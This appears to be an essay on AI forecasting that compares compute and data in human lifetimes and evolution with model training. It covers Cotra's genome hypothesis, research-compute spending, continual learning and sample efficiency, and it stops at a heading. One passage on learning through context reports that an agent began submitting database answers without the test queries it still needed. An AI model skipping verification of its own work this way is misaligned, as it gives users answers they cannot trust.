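Shuffling the weights of a digit network reduced its initial score to chance, so its success depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their typical sizes. In the video game BeamRider, performance before training stayed close to that of the fully trained network even at about 3,500-fold compression.

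These results show that a description hundreds of times smaller than a network can contain more than settings. The genome for the digit task had fewer than 2,000 parameters, yet it produced a network that could already recognize digits.

The networks did not learn any faster, however. On the photographs, a network that started at 76 percent improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76 percent through training, so the genome saved only a fixed amount of early training. Forecasters care more about whether natural selection gave people a faster way of learning. This experiment provides little evidence about that because it compressed connections, not learning rules.

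The team also tested whether a genome from one task helped with another. A genome for recognising digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. A genome for recognising photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights of the trained photograph network worked equally well but required 92 times as many parameters. The benefit came from the early layers, which probably detect features common to most images. When the researchers transferred only the last two layers, training was slower than from random weights.

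Compression sometimes produced better behaviour too. A simulated cheetah trained from scratch often learned to move by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. With a network generated from a genome, at only about fivefold compression, it ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the genome-generated networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than uncompressed networks, which had to unlearn their odd ways of moving.

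Finding a small genome took more training than solving the task directly. For the digits, the team ran 500 rounds, each using a sixth of the training images, which equals about 83 passes through the whole set. An ordinary network needed about 20 passes. The genome was over 300 times smaller than the network, but the search for it used about four times as many images, counting repeats. This comparison excludes the compute for training the genome itself.

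There are two obstacles to applying these results to brains. First, the experiment wrote what the large network had learned back into the genome, which animals can't do, so the compute it used doesn't show how long natural selection would take. Second, a human brain would need about 600,000-fold compression, far more than the team tested. Labels of 37 bits would be long enough to give every neuron in the brain its own, but nobody has shown that a network so heavily compressed would still work well.

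*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version of the method in which the genome gives a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value. This is closer to biology, where development is partly random. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the method to networks with several modules and internal loops that let them remember earlier inputs. On two small laboratory tasks, both much simpler than what a brain does, these networks coped better with increasing difficulty than networks trained directly.

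### Cotra's genome hypothesis

Cotra used the size of the genome to estimate how much a training run has to learn. Natural selection searched among compact genomes that produce large brains, a far smaller space than that of all possible brains. Engineers might be able to do the same. Her genome hypothesis keeps the network's speed at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but gives it only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome.

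As in her long-horizon hypothesis, the model has to learn how to learn quickly, so each data point lasts about as long as a generation. Cotra used a range of 1 to 32 years, with a middle value of about 5 years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds. Her formula for data gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ data points for a network with so few parameters. So:

10¹⁶ × (1.7 × 10⁸) × (2.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Her published median is about a tenth of this, because she combined probability distributions instead of single values. The same formula gave 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP for the long-horizon network, which has far more parameters.

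Taken literally, the hypothesis means that researchers could design a model with only 750 million parameters within a few years. Cotra doubted this. Each parameter would have to take part in over 10 million operations a second, compared with at most 1,000 in her estimates for ordinary networks. Designing such a model would require much more understanding of how brains develop, and gradient descent might not find good values for its parameters. If there were an easy way to build one, researchers would probably have used it already to save compute.

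Shuvaev and colleagues found a way to generate large networks from small ones, which makes this reading slightly more plausible. But they had to train the large network in the usual way, so their method saved only storage. Cotra's hypothesis would also need compression by a factor of about 400,000.

Cotra preferred a looser reading, in which engineers train an ordinary network of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and the genome only indicates how many of its data points have to be long. Such a network needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points by the formula. If 2.1 × 10¹⁰ of them last five years and the rest are very short, about 1 in 30,000 is long, and the average length is an hour and a half. That average is within her medium range, which helps explain why the genome and medium-horizon medians are only a factor of ten apart.

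Both readings equate a byte of genome with a parameter, a convenient assumption with little evidence behind it. Cotra noted that a more careful estimate would consider how much of the genome concerns the brain.

She also tested the hypothesis on a smaller problem. A mouse has about as many letters in its genome as a person, so a model with the abilities of a mouse should also need about 750 million parameters. She returned to her video-game network, which runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and assumed one hour-long data point per parameter:

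10¹¹ × 3,600 × (7.5 × 10⁸) = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

Cotra estimated that this would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Several companies could easily have paid that, and researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn new games quickly. She thought this was substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because her own formula gives about 29 data points per parameter for a network of this size. That raises the training compute to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the cost to about $65 million. This is less than the $200 million she estimated for an ordinary network but still about 65 times the cost of training AlphaStar, so it would not be surprising if nobody had spent that much on a model that learns video games.

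### Who pays for the search

Whatever the genome supplies, a newborn inherits it without repeating the search that produced it. The evolution anchor is an estimate of the compute used in that search, and its 10⁴¹ FLOP equals the compute in 10¹⁷ human lifetimes. The usual compute figure for an AI model also leaves out the search for good settings, as in the arcade example.

A fair comparison has to treat both sides alike. A forecaster can compare one lifetime with one final training run, which leaves out the search in both cases, or can include the search by adding evolution to the lifetime and the laboratory's experiments to the run. Comparing all of evolution with a single final run makes machine learning look more efficient than it is, while comparing one lifetime with a company's whole research programme makes it look less efficient.

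Laboratories keep the search affordable by doing much of it on small models. An engineer might try a few learning rates on networks of several sizes and see which works best at each size. If the best rate falls steadily as the networks grow, the engineer can extend the pattern to a network that is too expensive to train twice. The engineer can also plot each small network's error against its compute and extend the curve to predict the large network's error. If a new idea lowers the whole curve, it is probably worth using in the final run.

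This can save a great deal of compute, since a hundred test runs that each use a thousandth of the final run's compute add only a tenth to the total. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, extensive tuning isn't feasible on a run of that size. The company therefore developed training methods that behave predictably as models grow, and used models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute to predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance. Small tests aren't always enough, because an idea can work in a small model and fail in a large one. Finding that out takes larger tests, which use more compute.

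Pope guessed in 2023 that OpenAI had probably used less compute in total to tune GPT-4's design and training than it used in the final training run. He also pointed to a training method with two nested loops, in which the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much compute as the outer one. Researchers later got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. Pope took this as support for his argument that engineers won't copy evolution's balance between learning and selection.

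Later estimates of company spending suggest a different share for the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of the final runs behind released models with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
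| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, basic research, generating artificial training data, and training models they never released. In total, research compute cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs.

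These shares are rough estimates. Documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 listed $3 billion in spending on training and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which gives $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the largest run, GPT-4.5, based on 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Much of the uncertainty in MiniMax's share comes from one video model, and excluding its training lowers the share to about 12 percent.

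Money is also an imperfect measure of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. If OpenAI's other research got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs' share of operations would be about 18 percent instead of 9.6 percent.

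Pope's guess could still be right about tuning in the narrow sense, since the spending estimates cover a later period and include a great deal of other research. But his broader view that companies put most of their compute into one large run doesn't match the estimates for any of the three companies. This correction barely weakens his argument against the comparison with evolution, because a laboratory's research used the equivalent of four to ten final runs, whereas the evolution anchor is equivalent to 10¹⁷ lifetimes.

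Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers. Most of it went to research and development, which includes both final training runs and experiments.

For forecasting, this means that a company needs access to several times the compute of the final run before it can develop a new kind of model. The increase is about one order of magnitude, which is less than the uncertainty about the brain's speed. Including compute from earlier years adds little. If a company's research compute triples every year, all its earlier years together come to only half of the current year's total.

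Later developers may pay less, because they can learn from published papers, hire experienced researchers or train on the output of leading models. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did spend a larger share, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Another Epoch AI analysis concludes that copying hasn't removed the need for expensive experiments. Three companies are too few to settle how much learning from others helps.

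None of these totals includes the researchers' own thinking. Zador notes that the structure of the visual cortex helped inspire convolutional networks, which apply the same small detector at every position in an image. People got that design from studying brains, so no computer had to search for it. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brains of a thousand researchers perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the brains of a thousand researchers preparing a run of that size may do as much computation in a year as the run itself.

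## Learning throughout life and training before use

A training run ends when the engineer freezes the model's weights, but a human lifetime has no equivalent point because people learn while they act. Cotra counts compute up to age 32, though people do useful work well before that age and go on learning long after it. Anyone comparing a lifetime with a training run therefore has to decide how much of the lifetime counts as training. The comparison also raises the question of whether a model that has stopped learning can do what a person does.

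### Dividing up the compute

A language model uses about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token in training but only about 2 in use, because a model with fixed weights doesn't need the backward pass. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain covers both the signals the brain uses to act and the slower changes by which it learns. If a brain divided its work as a network in training does, only a third of that compute would be used for acting. Nobody knows whether it does, but a factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of the brain's speed.

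The choice of what to count on the model's side of the comparison matters much more. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in training, and one copy needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it reads or writes. At four tokens a second, close to the speed at which people read, a copy running for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, would use 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A person who spends 32 years growing up and another 32 working uses 10²⁴ FLOP in each period.

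| Comparison | Person (FLOP) | GPT-3 (FLOP) | Person's total divided by GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing up, against the training run | 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3 |
| Growing up and working, against training and running one copy | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²³ | 6 |
| Growing up and working, against running one copy and paying a millionth of the training | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,400 |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the accounting method alone. It doesn't measure efficiency, because GPT-3 couldn't do a person's work. Adding one copy's use to the training compute changes little, because 32 years of use takes less than half a percent of the compute that training took. Dividing the training compute among a million copies changes the result far more. Each copy's share is then 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five minutes of one brain's activity. With only about 220 copies, 32 years of use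 already takes as much compute as training did. People can't share their training like this, since every child has to grow up separately.

The top row helps answer when somebody could first train a human-level model, and the bottom row helps answer whether that model would then be cheaper than a person. A human life has no boundary between training and use, but this hardly affects either answer. Even moving the age at which growing up ends from 32 to 64 would only double the compute that counts as training.

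A model that kept learning while in use would need at most three times as much compute to run (6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 2). Its copies would also stop being identical, so the company running it would have to store different weights for each copy or find a way to merge what they had learned.

### Solving the same problem twice

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes thinks human-level AI will have to keep learning while people use it. If an AI thinks about a hard question for ten seconds, he expects what it learns in the first five to be essential to what it does in the next five. He says people work this way, and that without constant updating a person couldn't even carry on a conversation. He distinguishes this from a "boring" reason for continued learning, which is that developers might as well leave the learning algorithm on if it makes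 the product better.

In one of Byrnes's examples, a learner knows that demand curves usually slope down, which suggests that a higher minimum wage should put people out of work, but then finds that many studies show no such effect. The learner has to reach a subtler view that fits both, and can then build on it. A person does this the same way at school and at work, but a model whose weights are frozen after training needs two methods. During training, gradient descent changes the weights. During use, the network has to reach the same understanding through temporary activity alone. Byrnes considers this kind of understanding more or less the core problem of AGI, so he thinks developers are unlikely to solve it twice by unrelated methods.

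Byrnes also saw a difficulty in training the second method. If a developer wants a model that can learn biology from a textbook and rewards it for correct answers on a quiz, the model can succeed either by learning from the book or by already knowing biology. The more it knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to learn. This problem did not arise in natural selection because the genome is too small to hold the textbook. Byrnes called this the weakest part of his argument. He expected that if successors to GPT-3 became AGI, it would be because their developers kept the learning algorithm running during use.

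Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. Each step the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use a conclusion from the first half of an answer in the second half without any change to its weights. The argument has therefore failed as a claim about ten seconds of thought. It is hard to defend even for a few hours of thought, since models with fixed weights now complete many tasks that take people that long. Gradient descent did produce a second way of working things out, in networks that already contained a great deal of knowledge.

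Byrnes also doubted GPT-3 because it could take in only a limited amount of text at once. That limit has risen far above GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, but it still exists. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that if a model records its work as screenshots, 1 million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer use. Ten million hold about six hours, and 10 billion hold eight months of continuous use, or about three years of forty-hour weeks. If text and audio are enough to record the work, around 40 million tokens might cover several months.

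Keeping experience in the input also takes extra compute, because in an ordinary model the compute used by attention for each new token grows in proportion to the number of tokens before it. Each fact kept in the input therefore adds a little compute to every later token, while a fact stored in the weights adds none.

In a 2023 online exchange, one participant argued that weights allow a kind of learning that no context window does. Mathematicians could spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, likewise kept improving the longer it trained. The participant said language models had no equivalent. They compared a context window to ten minutes of experience, and said that nothing a person could see or hear in that time would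 give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch.

Another participant replied that developers can usually train a model on whatever it has worked out in its context, but had put little effort into this because more text was easier to get. Learning this way might take five times as much compute as learning from text, or at worst a hundred times. A third participant added that this method works only where a model can judge answers better than it can produce them, as in games and mathematics.

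The chemistry example shows that deep understanding takes time, but not that the understanding has to be in the weights, since a large enough context window could also fill up over months. The example of the mathematicians in the locked building is better, because what they learn changes how they think about everything afterwards, and they never run out of room for it. Whether language models can match the mathematicians depends on how well developers can move knowledge from the context into the weights.

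### Replay and sleep

Brains seem to make a similar transfer, partly during sleep. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes two processes that turn new memories into lasting ones. The first starts during or soon after the experience, while the person is awake, and stabilises the new memory. The second happens later, during sleep, when the hippocampus replays recent patterns of activity in short bursts, in time with slower rhythms in the cortex. This replay strengthens and reorganises the memories and helps the cortex store them.

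Brains learn partly in batches. They collect experience during the day and go over it at night, much as a developer collects data and then trains a model on it. If a person sleeps eight hours a day, a third of the 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime is used while the brain is learning but hardly acting. A brain and a frozen model therefore differ partly in when they learn. A developer who retrained a model every night on the day's work would follow a schedule much closer to the brain's than one who releases a new model twice a year.

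Byrnes has written that a person can remember a stranger's name for sixty seconds because of continual learning. A reader doubted this because sedatives such as Rohypnol block lasting memories but apparently leave people able to remember a name for a few minutes. If that is right, brief memories don't depend on the process that makes lasting ones, and the brain has something like a language model's context window. Byrnes replied that the hippocampus reliably changes its synapses after a single experience, while most of the cortex needs several. He suggested that the drug might stop temporary changes at the synapses from becoming permanent, but said he was very unsure of the biochemistry.

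The reader's point partly weakens the argument about solving the problem twice. If brains also handle new information in two ways, a model that does so is no stranger than a person. But in a healthy brain the two ways are connected, so a person can still know next year what they learned in a conversation today. Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow the present but can't form new long-term memories. By this comparison, the frozen model lacks the connection between the two ways of handling new information.

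### Learning without forgetting

The simplest way to make the connection is to keep training the model while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which the changes that store new information damage what the network had already learned. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a service for updating a model's weights from its experience in use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger.

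In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in nearly the simplest possible case. They invented twenty facts, including one about a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them one at a time. They then asked it new questions about the first nineteen. Some questions only required stating the fact, while others required applying it or combining it with something else the model knew.

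The model answered 1 percent of these questions correctly when the training repeated each fact in two fixed wordings, and 46 percent when it used 24 varied examples of each fact. The team then traced the difference to how it had taught the later facts. It trained the model on one fact and then on ten others. When it taught the ten with repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8 or 9 percent of the questions about the original fact, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When the team used varied examples for the ten, the model answered 44 to 48 percent correctly.

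The lost facts had not entirely disappeared. Training on a fact raises the probability the model assigns to a plain statement of it. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact after repeated-statement training, about 69 percent of that increase typically remained. This suggests that later training can make a fact hard to use without erasing it. Even so, losing half of twenty facts is a poor result for a method that would have to work for months. A model that has the fact in its input does far better, answering 91 percent of the questions, though under a more lenient marking scheme.

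Other researchers have redesigned the network so that only some of its weights can change. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that trains on a text while reading it. An ordinary model looks back at every earlier token when it processes a new one, but this model looks back only about 8,000 tokens and relies on its weights for anything older. About every 1,000 tokens, gradient descent adjusts the weights to predict those tokens better, for a total of 128 updates over a text of 128,000 tokens. Only weights in the last quarter of the network are updated, and each layer there also has a set of weights that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

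The model also needs suitable starting weights. Ordinary pretraining optimizes the weights to predict text well without further updates. The team's outer loop optimizes them to predict text well after updates, by running the updates on each training text and measuring the error throughout. In a small test, updating the weights helped little without this preparation, but with it the model did almost as well as one that could use all of the earlier text. At 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, the full version predicted text slightly better than an ordinary model and ran 2.7 times as fast.

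This result is relevant to Byrnes's argument because the same method, gradient descent on the next token, builds the model's knowledge before use and extends it during use, so the developer doesn't need two unrelated solutions. Training during use also takes less compute than full training, by the usual arithmetic about 3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, because the backward pass covers only a quarter of the network. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that on long texts, training during use can be a better use of compute than having the model write more reasoning. But 128,000 tokens is only about nine hours of reading at a human pace, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen to the weights after a year.

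Behrouz and colleagues at Google tried to fill the gap between temporary and permanent memory in language models. In an ordinary model, attention responds to every token, while the layers that store long-term knowledge don't change after training. In their design, called Hope, different layers change at different rates. The fast layers soon lose what they learn, but the slow ones retain it better, so the model can partly recover what the fast layers have lost. Another part of Hope modifies itself by producing the targets for its own updates and setting the size of each one, though the rule it uses is learned in ordinary training.

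To test the layered memory, the team gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that few people speak, and asked for translations into English. An ordinary model performed adequately when given only one of the languages, but its scores fell sharply when it was given both, one after the other. Given both in the same way, a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's single-language scores. The continual-learning tests started from existing models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the team says that forgetting is not "solved" in general. A network has limited room, so it has to lose some information to store more.

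### Context and weights compared

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning through context with learning through weights. To learn through its context, the model kept records of past attempts in its input. To learn through its weights, it used reinforcement learning on its own results. The model had 9 billion parameters and worked through four series of related tasks, 109 in all. In one series it fixed faults in a single software project, and in another it took measurements in a simulated laboratory. The study scored only the sixteen attempts the model made at each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

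| How the model learned | Average success |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 37.0% |
| Context only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Most of the gain came from putting earlier attempts in the model's context. The model stopped repeating earlier lookups and finished sooner, but it also began to skip checks that it still needed. In the database series, it increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to test it. After the team added reinforcement learning, the model resumed most of these checks without resuming the needless lookups. It seems to have learned how to use its records from the weight updates, not from the records alone.

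These series were short (21 to 44 tasks each), which may favour context. In the longest, the database series, the best context method scored 32.7 percent and weights alone scored 33.1 percent. One series cannot show that weights do better in the long run, but this result is what one would expect if records become less useful as they pile up.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found weaknesses both in methods that rewrite a model's instructions and in methods that train its weights. It tested eight methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, which worked through three unrelated subjects in turn. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions but not its weights, improved results on financial questions by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all of the gain when the model moved on to biology. Another trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous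 version, and it was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But models trained this way were slow to drop outdated facts, a fault the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning was best at replacing old facts but did badly when the rewards were unreliable.

Learning in the context and learning in the weights each make up for some of the other's faults, so several groups now combine them. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats the context as a fast set of weights that absorbs the details of a task, so that the model's actual weights can change less. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the examples that reinforcement learning alone needed, and it caused less forgetting. The split between context and weights resembles the one between the hippocampus and the cortex.

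### What models in use do now

Frontier models handle long tasks mostly by keeping records. In a step called compaction, the model writes a summary when its input fills up and continues from there. On one long game-playing benchmark, Epoch AI has most models do this at 250,000 tokens. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that such summaries do the same job as written memories, and predicts that both will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. It also reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, treats old notes as important even when they are irrelevant to the task.

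*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leading models of spring 2026 gained from experience. In one test, a model answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. The database has odd conventions, such as listing electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars, which the model can discover once and reuse. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

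The team ran each system with and without its earlier experience and divided the difference in scores by the largest possible gain. A system that scored 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it would have achieved 25 percent of the possible gain. The best result was 25.4 percent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to its whole history. The same model with a notepad it had to update reached 18.2 percent. A system that maintains a playbook of lessons came tenth with 8.6 percent, at the highest cost of any system. Models often kept a mistaken early conclusion even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

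Companies have released stronger models since then, so the 25 percent figure is probably out of date for the best models. The more lasting result is that elaborate memory systems did worse than simply keeping everything, because these models were not yet good at choosing what to remember.

None of the systems in that test changed its weights. In late 2025, Behrouz and colleagues described language models as largely static once in use, and there is no public sign that the leading companies have changed this for their main products. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that experimental models that learn continually are far below commercial scale, and that companies instead mix old data with new when they retrain, or add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model.

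People disagree about how long this will last. In the October 2025 interview, Patel suggested that continual learning might emerge by itself if developers trained models on tasks that ran over many sessions, as in-context learning had emerged from pretraining. Karpathy was sceptical, according to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, a blogger's summary. He said that the existing design already allowed in-context learning, but that a model with fixed weights has no means of changing itself between uses. He thought that people distil their experience into something like weights and that models would need a new design to do the same. By contrast, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from recent research that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 support this view, but only for small models and short periods.

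Forgetting may not be the only reason companies keep weights frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to updating a model in use is the loss of its certification, rather than the computing time. The benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and, often, outside approval that a model receives before and after release all apply to one exact set of weights. Once the weights change, nobody has tested the model that people are using. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering the released file. If the paper is right about certification, companies could have a reliable method of continual learning and still stop training before release.

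## How much data and compute people and models need

During training, a language model processes far more text than any person could read. If people manage with less because they learn better, the compute in a human lifetime may be a poor guide to how much compute today's methods need. The size of the difference in data depends on what counts as data, and needing more data doesn't always mean needing more compute.

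### Counting words and games

Cotra estimated in 2020 that GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, OpenAI's Dota program on 200 lifetimes of play and AlphaStar on 10,000. Each lifetime is a billion seconds of only reading or playing, without sleep. At three words a second, someone would read 3 billion words in that time, many more than a real person ever takes in.

Patel's claim of a million-fold gap starts from what people actually hear and read, which he puts at about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years with 16 waking hours a day then give:

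2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

He rounds this to 200 million tokens and estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many as a person gets, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as many. The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion, so his headline figure describes the upper part of his range.

Children may hear even less than this. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) found from all-day audio recordings that adults speak a few million words a year around young children, which would add up to tens of millions by age 12. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on small amounts of text, use a round figure of 100 million words by age 13. The table compares these counts with the totals developers have reported for some of their models.

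| Learner | Words or tokens | Compared with 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Child to age 13, BabyLM's figure | 100 million | half |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 1,500 times |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15 trillion | 75,000 times |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 180,000 times |

The figure for GPT-3 rises from 100 lifetimes to 1,500 here only because the lifetime used is shorter. But the gap between people and models has also grown more than a hundredfold since 2020, because developers found it worthwhile to keep adding training text.

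Practice at a game is harder to count than text. Cotra's estimate of 10,000 lifetimes for AlphaStar comes to about 320,000 years of play, while *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 essay, uses 60,000 years. DeepMind's description of the training set-up implies about 13,300 years, because twelve groups of computers each generated roughly 25,000 steps of play a second for 44 days, and each step covered about 0.37 seconds of the game.

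The essay compares its 60,000 years with a deliberately exaggerated human player, who has played StarCraft for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. By this comparison, AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much practice. With the lowest figure, it would be nearly 600 times as much. Real professionals practise far less than this imaginary player, so the gap is large whichever figure is used.

Patel thinks more and better data, much of it written by paid experts, has driven most of the recent progress in AI. As evidence, he points out that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can collect training data by querying a public model, but it can't copy the training methods that way. The short gap is some evidence for his view, but rivals can also learn training methods by reading published research and hiring one another's staff.

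### Whether the senses close the gap

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 lecture that a four-year-old has already received more data than a language model. He counted 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours:

(2 × 10⁶) × 10 × (5.8 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

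A collection of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child receives nearly 60 times as much data.

LeCun's rate per fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. That is roughly 10 bits per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's rate, and it lowers the child's total to about 140 terabytes. The largest reported text collections have since grown to about 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes. The two totals are then within a factor of two, which still suggests that the million-fold gap comes from counting only words.

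Gwern calls the raw bitrate "meaningless" because so much of the input is redundant. For example, someone who spends an hour at a computer sees nearly the same room throughout. He notes that attempts to measure the information in an image usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that quite small models learn to handle images.

If a scene is worth 500 tokens and a person sees a new one every second, eighteen years of waking life would supply about 190 billion tokens. With a new scene every ten seconds, the total would be 19 billion. Patel estimates tens to hundreds of billions for all the senses. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens has about 190 times as much data as a person who has taken in 190 billion, a gap a thousand times smaller than the one for words alone.

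People born blind or deaf provide better evidence than any of these calculations. Gwern and Patel both note that such people generally have normal intelligence, even though blindness removes most of the total sensory data. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is convincing evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on a huge volume of visual data. It doesn't show that a child could learn from text alone, because a blind child who hears the word "cup" has probably held a cup.

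Gwern also doubts that being able to choose what to explore explains why children learn quickly. They often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they try a new game they seem to act largely at random. Having a body doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Training on robot data has given models no noticeable advantage at other tasks, whereas robots have benefited from models trained on text. This evidence is limited to the methods researchers have tried so far, and a learner more like a child might benefit more from having a body.

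The difference between how people and models learn is clear in robotics, where no dataset is as large as the internet. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to train robots for complex, open-ended work.

### Models trained on a child's share of data

Researchers can study the gap directly by training a model on about as much data as a child gets. Entrants in the BabyLM challenge train models on at most 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, from sources such as children's books, subtitles and speech addressed to children. One of the tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

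In the first contest, in 2023, Charpentier and Samuel won both tracks with a model called ELC-BERT. It chose correctly in about 85 percent of pairs after training on 100 million words, and in about 80 percent after training on 10 million. Meta's Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored about 84 percent, and individual people scored about 89 percent. For this sort of grammar, training on 100 million words was enough to match a model trained on thousands of times as many.

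The following year, the same pair's GPT-BERT model did better on grammar than on knowledge of the world. It scored about 86 percent on BLiMP, a grammar test, but only about 58 percent on EWoK, which tests basic facts about objects, people and space and on which guessing gives 50 percent. The 2024 contest also had a track for models trained on both images and text, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models.

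Other experiments use what one child saw and heard. In a collection called SAYCam, a baby wore a head camera for short periods from the age of 6 months to 25 months. Vong and colleagues (2024) took 61 hours of one child's recordings, about 1 percent of that child's waking time, and trained a network to match 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. They then tested whether the network could pick which of four frames a word described. It was right about 62 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67 percent. The child-trained network scored only about 35 percent on clean pictures of objects from outside the recordings.

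So a network can learn what some words refer to from a tiny sample of a child's life, without special mechanisms for language. The network didn't learn to talk, which most two-year-olds have begun to do. Its poor result on new pictures suggests that it learned how things look in one family's home more than what the words mean in general.

The closest match between animal and machine data comes from a study of chicks. Pandey and colleagues (2023) raised chicks in chambers where they could see only one object, shown on a screen. They then recreated the chambers in a video-game engine and trained image networks on what a chick moving through them would see. Both the chicks and the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles.

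Gwern concludes from comparisons like these that networks learn about as well as people or animals from small amounts of data, which makes it puzzling that pretraining takes so much text. Part of the explanation may be that the experiments tested grammar and the shapes of common objects, which recur so often that a small sample covers them. A model that has to answer questions about chemistry, tax law and thousands of programming libraries needs text about each, and much of that text is rare. But no person learns all of those subjects either, so a fair comparison would train a model on one person's education and test it for one person's skills, which none of these experiments came close to doing.

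Another kind of test compares people and models on something new to both. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues asked models to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book and a short word list. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100 when translating into English, against 51.6 for a person who had learned from the same materials. The gap is small on this test, which measures the sort of learning that *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* proposes measuring instead of pretraining.

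### Spending compute to save data

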